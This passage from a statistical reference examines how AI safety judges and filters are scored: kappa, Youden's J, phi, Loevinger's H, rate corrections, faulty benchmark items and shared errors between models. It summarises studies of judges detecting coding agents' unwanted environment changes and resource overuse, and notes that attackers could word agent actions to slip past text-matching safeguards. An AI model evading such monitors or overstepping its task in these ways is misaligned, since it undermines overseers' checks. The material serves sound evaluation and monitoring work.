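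These kappas pool all seven questions, which can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90% of responses on one question and for 10% on another. A judge that always answers "yes" on the first question and "no" on the second, without reading the responses, has a pooled kappa of 0.80 but a kappa of 0 on each question. Reese and colleagues also report the questions separately. For the majority vote, kappa ranged from 0.34 on whether a response embellished the delusion to 0.97 on whether it failed to suggest professional help.

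### How a judge shrinks the gap between two models

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Stephane Collot and colleagues at Meta argue that testers should choose judges by Youden's J, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges identically. Their argument starts from the violation rate that a judge measures:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate) = FPR + J × true rate

If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the FPR cancels when the tester subtracts one measured rate from the other:

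measured gap = J × true gap

For example, suppose two models violate a policy in 10% and 4% of their responses, and the judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. The measured rates are 17.0% and 12.8%. The judge's errors multiply the 6-point gap by J, which is 0.70, and shrink it to 4.2 points. The worse model seems to violate the policy 1.3 times as often as the better one, instead of 2.5 times.

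Collot and colleagues also argue against using kappa to choose judges. They consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the true labels are known, since the aim is to measure accuracy and not consistency between two raters. I don't find this convincing, because even when the true labels are known, a judge that never flags anything is right about most responses if violations are rare. J itself gives such a judge a score of 0. Their stronger objection is that kappa depends on the share of violations in the labelled set, which often differs from the share in the benchmark the judge will label.

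But J leaves something out as well. A judge with many false alarms adds random noise to the measured rates, and that noise can hide a gap even when J is high. For a small gap, the noise is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of responses the judge flags. With perfect labels it would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true violation rate. Dividing the judge's ratio of gap to noise by the ratio with perfect labels gives

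J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)) = phi

If the two models' responses are independent samples, detecting the same small gap therefore takes about 1/phi² times as many responses as it would with perfect labels. For the judge in the example, phi is 0.50 at a violation rate of 7%, so it takes about four times as many.

### What the simulation assumed

Collot and colleagues tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three candidate judges and five models. Every judge labelled 200 responses from each model, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then used each of four scores to choose a judge, based on the judges' results on 800 other responses with known labels. One of these scores, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for acceptable responses.

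| Score used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ordering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

(The paper's appendix gives the sample sizes for these results as 2,000 and 2,000 instead of 200 and 800.) Accuracy did worse as violations became rarer in the labelled set, and its loss was more than twice as large in sets with 0.5–5% violations as in sets with 30–70%. More labels helped all four scores, but most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 to 2,000.

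The simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR uniformly at random from 0 to 1. Half the judges were therefore worse than guessing, and in one scenario out of eight all three were. Few testers would have such a shortlist. The models' violation rates ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 25%, far above the rate on many safety tests. Each judge also had the same error rates on every model. The results are good evidence against choosing by accuracy or F1, but the simulation didn't include kappa or phi, so it can't show that J is better than either.

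An example from Collot and colleagues suggests that choosing the judge with the higher J can be a mistake. In the example, 20% of responses are violations. The first judge has a TPR of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.025, while the second has a TPR of 0.20 and no false alarms. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.61 against 0.60. But by this reference's calculation, the first judge has a lower phi, at 0.35 against 0.41, and a tester using it would need about a third more responses to detect the same small gap.

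### Two judges and six scores

In another of the paper's examples, 83 of the 1,000 responses are violations. We calculated kappa, phi and H in the next table from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Phi | 0.427 | 0.423 |
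| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, four for each extra violation caught. It therefore scores higher on any measure that weights a miss more than about four times as heavily as a false alarm. J weights a miss 11 times as heavily, kappa about 3 times at these scores, and phi just over 4 times, so the judges nearly tie on phi. H counts only the misses here.

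Kappa is higher for B on this labelled set, but it would be higher for A if more than about one response in seven were a violation, even with the same error rates. J is higher for A whatever the share of violations, but this result is based on only 83 violations. A's lead of 0.12 in J has a standard error of roughly 0.07 if the judges' errors are independent, and B's lead of 0.04 in kappa is well within what chance would produce.

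Phi is the most useful score for a tester who wants to compare models, and it shows that the choice of judge hardly matters at this violation rate. With either judge, detecting a small gap between models takes about 5.5 times as many responses as with perfect labels. Judge B is slightly more efficient if the models violate the policy in fewer than 7% of responses, and A if they do so more often. The choice is clearer for other uses. A tester who publishes the measured rate without correcting it should prefer B, because the true rate is 8.3% and B measures 11.6%, while A measures 19.6%. A team that wants to find violations and has people to review every flagged response should probably prefer A.

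Real judges differ more than these two do. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. About 20% of the responses were unsafe. Qwen3Guard can also label a response "disputed", which the tester has to count as either safe or unsafe. J and kappa in this table are calculated from the published rates.

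| Judge | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | F1 | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 79.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed = safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed = unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
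| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | 0.21 | −0.25 | −0.14 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest accuracy, but even its best result is less than four points above that of a program that flags nothing. YuFeng-XGuard leads on F1, J and kappa, so a tester can choose it without first deciding between J and kappa. The reference labels also contain errors, because other AI models assigned most of them and three experts checked only a sample.

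### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Several papers from 2026 report judges that agree with people, or with each other, on most responses but have a kappa near zero. This may be because the labelled set contains too few violations to show whether the judge can recognise them, or because the judge fails to recognise them even when there are enough. A tester can find out which by counting the violations and checking how many the judge caught.

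In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used judges to find unwanted behaviour in the logs of AI coding agents. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the paper compares three judges with the majority label. It doesn't give the number of rare cases, meaning runs to which people gave the less common label, but for each of the three checks below, only one number fits the published percentages and kappas.

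| Check | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Rare cases | Judge agreed on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Changes to the environment | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Excessive use of resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Excessive use of resources | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 103 |
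| Reading the right files | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 29 | 2 | 3 |
| Reading the right files | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 29 | 23 or 24 | 1 or 2 |

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas on environment changes and resource use to the rarity of violations. They also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with very long logs. The counts partly support the rarity explanation. A judge that missed all three resource violations could still have a TPR as high as 63%, and missing the single environment violation is almost no evidence about a judge's TPR.

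The explanation doesn't work for file reading. Claude agreed with people on only 2 of the 29 rare cases, while Gemini agreed on at least 23. Claude's kappa of 0.08 is therefore evidence of a real failure, which its 85% agreement hides.

The FPR can be informative even when violations are too rare to measure the TPR. DeepSeek wrongly flagged about half the runs for excessive resource use and Claude wrongly flagged one, a difference that a kappa of 0.01 doesn't show. Gemini flagged 14 runs for environment changes, and people agreed with none of those flags. Do and colleagues still chose Gemini as their main judge, and it labelled one agent as making unnecessary environment changes in 53% of system tasks. I would want people to check a sample of those flagged runs before I relied on that figure.

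Khandelwal (2026), in *ADVERSABENCH*, used three judges to confirm failures that an automated attacker had provoked in a small model. Pairs of judges agreed on 80–87% of verdicts, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. The judges passed 1, 3 and 3 responses, and no two judges passed the same one. The paper says the agreement rates and kappas cover 45 prompts, but those counts reproduce them exactly with 30, the size of its pilot study. With 45, agreement would be 87–91% and the kappas would be −0.03 to −0.07.

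The study's method also makes a low kappa likely. The attacker keeps trying until the judges confirm a failure, so the final data apparently leave out every response that all three judges passed. That removes most of the cases where two judges could have agreed on a pass. Khandelwal reads the near-zero kappas as a "prevalence signal" and recommends reporting disagreement by type of task. Disagreement ranged from 0% for reasoning to 33% for following instructions. These rates show where the judges differ, but not how well they would separate passes from failures in a normal mix of responses.

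In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges assessed whether 300 responses giving advice in areas such as finance were safe. They agreed 74–79% of the time, depending on the language, but Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. Alpha extends Scott's pi to any number of raters, and 0 again means chance agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe while the other judges called most of them safe, so a shortage of unsafe verdicts can't explain the low alphas. On violence and other overt harms, the same judges had alphas of 0.42 to 0.61.

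Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judges don't share a definition of safety, and they recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. They also tested whether each judge gave the same verdict after translation into five other languages. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the responses, was perfectly consistent on the safety of the advice, apparently because it labelled every response safe. Its alpha is undefined, which describes the evidence better than 100% consistency does.

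*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. This avoids an alarming kappa value but doesn't show whether the judge can tell the labels apart, since all three measures can be high for a judge that always gives the most common label. On one of the paper's sets, people confirmed 49 of 50 labels, which corresponds to a PABAK of 0.96.

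Outside safety, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper attributes the gap to balanced labels raising it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 84.9% and kappa of 0.511 imply a chance agreement of 69%, whereas two balanced labels would give 50%.

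If the labelled set has too few violations, the tester needs to find more, because changing the coefficient won't help. Labelling at random is inefficient when only 1 response in 200 is a violation. A tester can instead ask people to label every response that any candidate judge flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, and then weight the results to account for how likely each response was to be sampled. Yang and colleagues similarly had experts check 20% of the responses on which three AI models agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those on which all three differed.

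### Correcting a measured violation rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true violation rate by solving the earlier equation for it:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and notes that the correction assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR. The formula resembles a chance correction, with the judge's FPR as the floor and its TPR as the ceiling.

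Suppose judge A flags 20% of one model's responses and 17% of another's. With its TPR of 0.759 and FPR of 0.145, the corrected rates are

(0.200 − 0.145) / 0.614 = 9.0% and (0.170 − 0.145) / 0.614 = 4.1%

Like a chance correction that is the same for every model, this correction doesn't change the models' order, and the wider gap (4.9 points instead of 3.0) is no stronger evidence of a difference. If A flagged only 12% of a third model's responses, the corrected rate would be −4%. A negative rate means that the model's violations are too rare for this judge to measure, or that the judge's FPR on that model is below 14.5%.

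The correction has three sources of sampling error: the measured rate, the FPR and the TPR. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the estimate behaves in large samples. An approximate formula is

standard error = √[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / J

where m is the measured rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of benchmark responses, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of acceptable and violating responses in the labelled set. For the model with a corrected rate of 9.0%, 1,000 benchmark responses and the 1,000 labelled ones give a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 14.4%. Perfect labels on the same 1,000 benchmark responses would give a standard error of 0.9 points. An unlimited number of benchmark responses would only reduce the corrected rate's standard error to 1.9 points, because the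 judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. Dividing by WildGuard's J of 0.20 on the Chinese test multiplies any error in the numerator by five, while dividing by YuFeng-XGuard's J of 0.51 about doubles it.

Collot and colleagues describe the ideal labelled set as balanced between violations and acceptable responses. That is reasonable for estimating J, but correcting a low violation rate works better with more acceptable responses, because most of the judge's mistakes are then false alarms. In the example, the best mix has about eight acceptable responses for every violation. With 500 of each, the part of the standard error that comes from the labelled set would rise from 1.9 to 2.4 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing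 the mix adaptively to make the interval as short as possible.

### When the judge errs more on one model than another

The correction can make comparisons between models less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two models each violate a policy in 10% of responses, and the judge has a TPR of 0.80 on both. Its FPR is 0.05 on the first and 0.10 on the second, perhaps because the second adds long warnings that mention dangerous details.

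| | True rate | Measured rate | Corrected with an average FPR of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Second model | 10% | 17.0% | 13.1% |

The judge creates a gap of 4.5 points where there is none, and the correction widens it to 6.2 points. More benchmark responses would make the false gap look more certain.

A judge can favour responses from its own model family, which is why Reese and colleagues used judges that hadn't written any of the responses. A judge's error rate can also differ between models because models fail in different ways. In Yang and colleagues' study, the seven judges caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe responses when the model had to write an acrostic, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful content.

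The two kinds of acrostic prompt account for 24% of all unsafe responses to the disguised requests. If the four tested models failed on them equally often, responses to acrostics would make up about 42% of the unsafe responses from Qwen3.5, the safest model, but 16% of those from Kimi K2.5, the least safe. The judges would then miss a larger share of Qwen3.5's violations, which would exaggerate how much safer it is in relative terms.

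Judges can also miss unsafe responses on particular subjects. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) labels a response unsafe if at least two of three judges flag it. The judges' overall flag rates are similar, from 14% to 20%, and their pairwise kappas are 0.47 to 0.66. But on questions about fraud, ShieldGemma flags 0.2% of responses and WildGuard 16.2%. Because ShieldGemma flags so few, a response about fraud is in effect labelled unsafe only if both other judges flag it. A model that mostly fails on fraud would therefore be judged more leniently than one that mostly fails on explosives, where all three judges flag at least 24% of responses.

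The safest check is to have people label some responses from every model and estimate the TPR and FPR separately for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* contrasts the Rogan–Gladen correction with PPI++. Rogan–Gladen can reuse one labelled set if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, but PPI++ needs human labels for each model's own responses. In their simplest form, methods like PPI++ take the judge's measured rate and add the average difference (human minus judge) on the responses that have both labels. For example, if a judge flags 20% of a model's responses overall, but flags 21% of the human-labelled sample when people flag only 10% of it, the corrected rate is 20% − 11% = 9%.

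PPI++ also adjusts the weight given to the judge's labels, because a weak judge can add more noise than information. Judge labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction phi². For judge A, with a phi of 0.43, that is 18%, so a tester who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels per model would still need about 820, however many responses the judge labelled.

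## Comparing which items fail: faulty test questions and failures shared between models

A two-by-two table can also compare two test questions, by counting how many models pass each one, or two systems, by counting which items each gets wrong. Neither side of the table is then the ground truth, and the totals often differ because one question is harder or one system is more accurate. Loevinger's H removes the effect of that difference by dividing the observed association by the maximum those totals allow. This makes more sense here than for a detector, where it is a poor choice because the flag rate should match the base rate.

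### Loevinger's original purpose

Jane Loevinger wanted to know whether the questions on a test measure the same ability. If they do, anyone who can answer a hard question should also be able to answer an easier one.

| | Pass the easier | Fail the easier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the harder | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fail the harder | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Every model that passes the harder question also passes the easier one. Psychologists call this a Guttman pattern. The results are perfectly consistent, so H is 1, but phi is only 0.33 and kappa 0.19 because the pass rates differ. A useful test needs both easy and hard questions, so that difference isn't a fault.

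H can also be calculated from the number of models that pass the harder question but fail the easier one. Chance alone would produce 30 × 20/100 = 6 of them. If there were 3, H would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and if there were 6, it would be 0. A question with the wrong answer in its key tends to have a negative H with the other questions, because strong models fail it and weaker ones sometimes pass. A tester can therefore calculate H for each question against all the others and ask people to check the questions with the lowest values.

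### How well the coefficients find faulty questions

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compared many statistics for detecting faulty questions. They used models' answers to three HELM benchmarks and lists of questions that reviewers had found faulty. For each coefficient in the table below, they averaged each question's association with every other question, then ranked the questions from most to least suspicious. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty question ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

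Their own coefficient, the signed isotonic R², measures the share of variation in one question's results that is explained by a non-decreasing function of another question's results. For questions scored pass or fail, it equals phi squared with the sign of phi.

| Coefficient | High-school maths | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.885 | 0.841 | 0.827 |
| Kappa | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
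| Phi | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |

Kappa beats raw agreement on all three benchmarks, so correcting for chance helps. The three lower rows differ by less than 0.02 on each benchmark, which is too little to justify a strong preference among them.

Hardy and colleagues included H only in their second test, which ranked about 130 statistics. For each benchmark, they drew 20 random samples of 50 models and 200 questions. H came 20th, with an average rank of 35, while the new coefficient came first, with an average of 13. The two tied on MMLU at 0.91, but H scored lower on GSM8K (0.79 against 0.83) and high-school maths (0.79 against 0.85). The caption labels these figures percentile ranks, but they look like AUCs, since the worst statistics score 0.50. Because the new coefficient is a form of phi, the result suggests that dividing by the maximum made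 detection slightly worse.

One likely reason is that a question's difficulty helps identify whether it is faulty, and H removes much of that information. Models often fail a question because its answer key is wrong. The share of models that pass both a question and another one mostly reflects how easy the question is, and this share alone had AUCs of 0.59, 0.78 and 0.77 on the full data.

H is also noisy for very easy questions. Suppose 49 of 50 models pass one question and 30 pass another. H is 1 if the one model that fails the easy question also fails the harder one, and −0.67 if it passes the harder one. Phi changes much less, from 0.17 to −0.12.

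The lists of faulty questions may also favour some coefficients. They come partly from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used a correlation between questions to choose which ones experts should check. On the MMLU subjects, the experts apparently reviewed only the 50 most suspicious questions. A faulty question that correlates well with the others would then count as sound, which would make every correlation-based method look better than it is.

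### Applying the method to safety tests

Hardy and colleagues' three benchmarks all measure capability. Two test mathematics, and the third covers subjects from chemistry to US foreign policy. Truong and colleagues' nine benchmarks include one safety test, AIR-Bench, with 5,693 prompts and results from 41 models. Across the nine, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the 50 questions flagged on each benchmark. That figure should be compared with the fault rate among unflagged questions. When people checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, they found faults in about 30, nearly all of them in the automatic grading.

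One of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed its flagged prompts. A prompt written in slang asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to test whether models would repeat a stereotype. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored better. Another prompt asked how a family restaurant in Mumbai could keep its accounts digitally, and the grader passed any answer that mentioned consulting a professional. Correcting scores for chance would not remove faults like these, which reward models for misunderstanding a request or adding a stock phrase.

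Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, and AIR-Bench has only 41 models. They also found that correlations between questions detected faults in GSM8K better than Fleiss' kappa, a version of Scott's pi for many raters. One of their three methods is a "scalability" score based on Loevinger's work, but it differs from H because it divides the association by its expected sampling noise instead of its maximum. No published study seems to have tested H on a safety benchmark with known faulty items.

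A safety benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless prompts causes a further problem, because these methods assume that all questions measure one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and "contextual harm") explained 77% of the variation between 192 models' abilities. A strict model refuses both kinds of prompt, so it passes the harmful ones and fails the harmless ones. H between the two kinds can therefore be negative even if every prompt is sound, so a tester should look for faulty items within each kind separately.

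Item response models, which estimate how sharply each item separates stronger from weaker models, are the main alternative to coefficients like H. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used one to choose informative items from six safety benchmarks. This cut the number of items needed roughly a hundredfold where items differed greatly in how informative they were.

### Two filters that miss the same attacks

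Developers often use several filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose one filter misses 10% of attacks, another misses 20%, and both miss 8%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 2%. With the 8% overlap, kappa for their misses is 0.46, phi is 0.50 and H is 0.75.

Kappa can be at most 0.62 here, and phi at most 0.67, because the weaker filter must miss some attacks that the better one catches. H measures how far the overlap has moved from the chance level of 2% towards the limit of 10%, which here is three quarters of the way. H is also the share of the expected benefit lost to the overlap. Of every 100 attacks, the better filter misses 10. An independent partner that missed 20% would stop 8 of those, but this one stops 2, so three quarters of the expected benefit is lost.

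H still can't tell an operator which partner to choose. The next table pairs the filter that misses 10% with three possible partners.

| Partner | Partner misses | Both miss | Both miss by chance | Phi | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 8% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weak, independent | 40% | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate, overlapping | 2% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The accurate partner has the worst H but leaves the fewest attacks undetected. Its H of 1 means that the pair catches no more of these attacks than the accurate filter alone, so the operator could remove the other filter without missing any more of them. That would probably also reduce false alarms, which add up when either filter can block a request. For example, two filters that each independently flag 5% of harmless requests will together flag 9.75%.

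Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same actions, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two judge models each missed 10.5%. By chance, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, which gives an H of 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules was less accurate than either judge, missing 13.4%, yet the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected by chance. On these data, the rules were therefore a much better partner for a judge than the second judge was, despite being less accurate. But nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection outside the area they were written for.

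### Why lower correlation may hardly reduce shared errors

If p and q now stand for the two systems' error rates, the rate at which both fail is

joint error rate = pq + phi × √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

For the two original filters, this is 2% + 6% = 8%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and reported phi divided by its maximum, which equals H when the association is positive.

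Gorbett and colleagues measured joint errors first from each model's own yes-or-no answers, then from probes of its activations. After they matched the two methods' rates of "yes" answers, the joint error rate was 13.3% for the models' own answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. The average H was almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.36. Nearly all the improvement came from higher accuracy, since the part of the joint error rate expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models were given no such training.

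Pairing models from different families also did little to reduce joint errors. With the same probes, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the joint error rate dropped only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the joint error rate was slightly higher across families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team choosing a second model would learn far more by measuring the joint error rate than by checking who made the model.

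That measurement normally needs correct labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to get a minimum without them. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. With the "yes" rates matched, this check caught 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

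### Chance-adjusted overlap between models' mistakes

Two accurate models will usually be right about the same questions even if their errors are unrelated. *Error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this by calculating kappa from whether each answer is right or wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their alternative, CAPA, compares the options the models choose and can also use the probability each model gives to every option. They calculate chance agreement by assuming that each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 60% of all the questions. Chance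 agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41%, so CAPA is (0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 0.32.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

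*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or basic architecture.

Faulty questions could explain part of this trend. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of a benchmark's questions, two models that know every answer will each score 95%, be marked wrong on the same questions for the same answers, and have a CAPA of 1. Popular wrong options can also raise CAPA, because real mistakes aren't spread evenly across the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the chance level for each pair from the other models in the comparison, which should reduce this effect.

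### How accuracy limits the overlap

A difference in accuracy between two models limits their error consistency, just as unequal totals limit any other kappa. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that if the accuracies differ by d, kappa can't exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.80 for a gap of ten percentage points. Kappa can reach this limit only if the two accuracies average 50%, and the actual limit is much lower for accurate models.

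| Accuracy of the two models | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.80 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.62 |
| 95% and 85% | 0.46 |
| 99% and 89% | 0.15 |

H can reach 1 in every row, so it is useful to report alongside kappa when accuracies differ. Goel and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing models of similar accuracy.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate models as the share of questions on which one copies the other's result, assuming it succeeds or fails independently on the rest. When accuracies differ, neither kappa nor H reliably recovers the share copied. Suppose one model has a 10% error rate, and another copies half its results and errs on 30% of the rest. The copier's error rate is then 20%, kappa is 0.35 and H is 0.56, which is closer to the true share of 0.50. But if the source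 errs 20% of the time and the copier still copies half its results but is always right on the rest, kappa is 0.62 and H is 1.

Small test sets add uncertainty. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.5 was about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for systems that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When they resampled the data behind two well-known comparisons of image classifiers with people, many of the reported differences between classifiers were not statistically significant.
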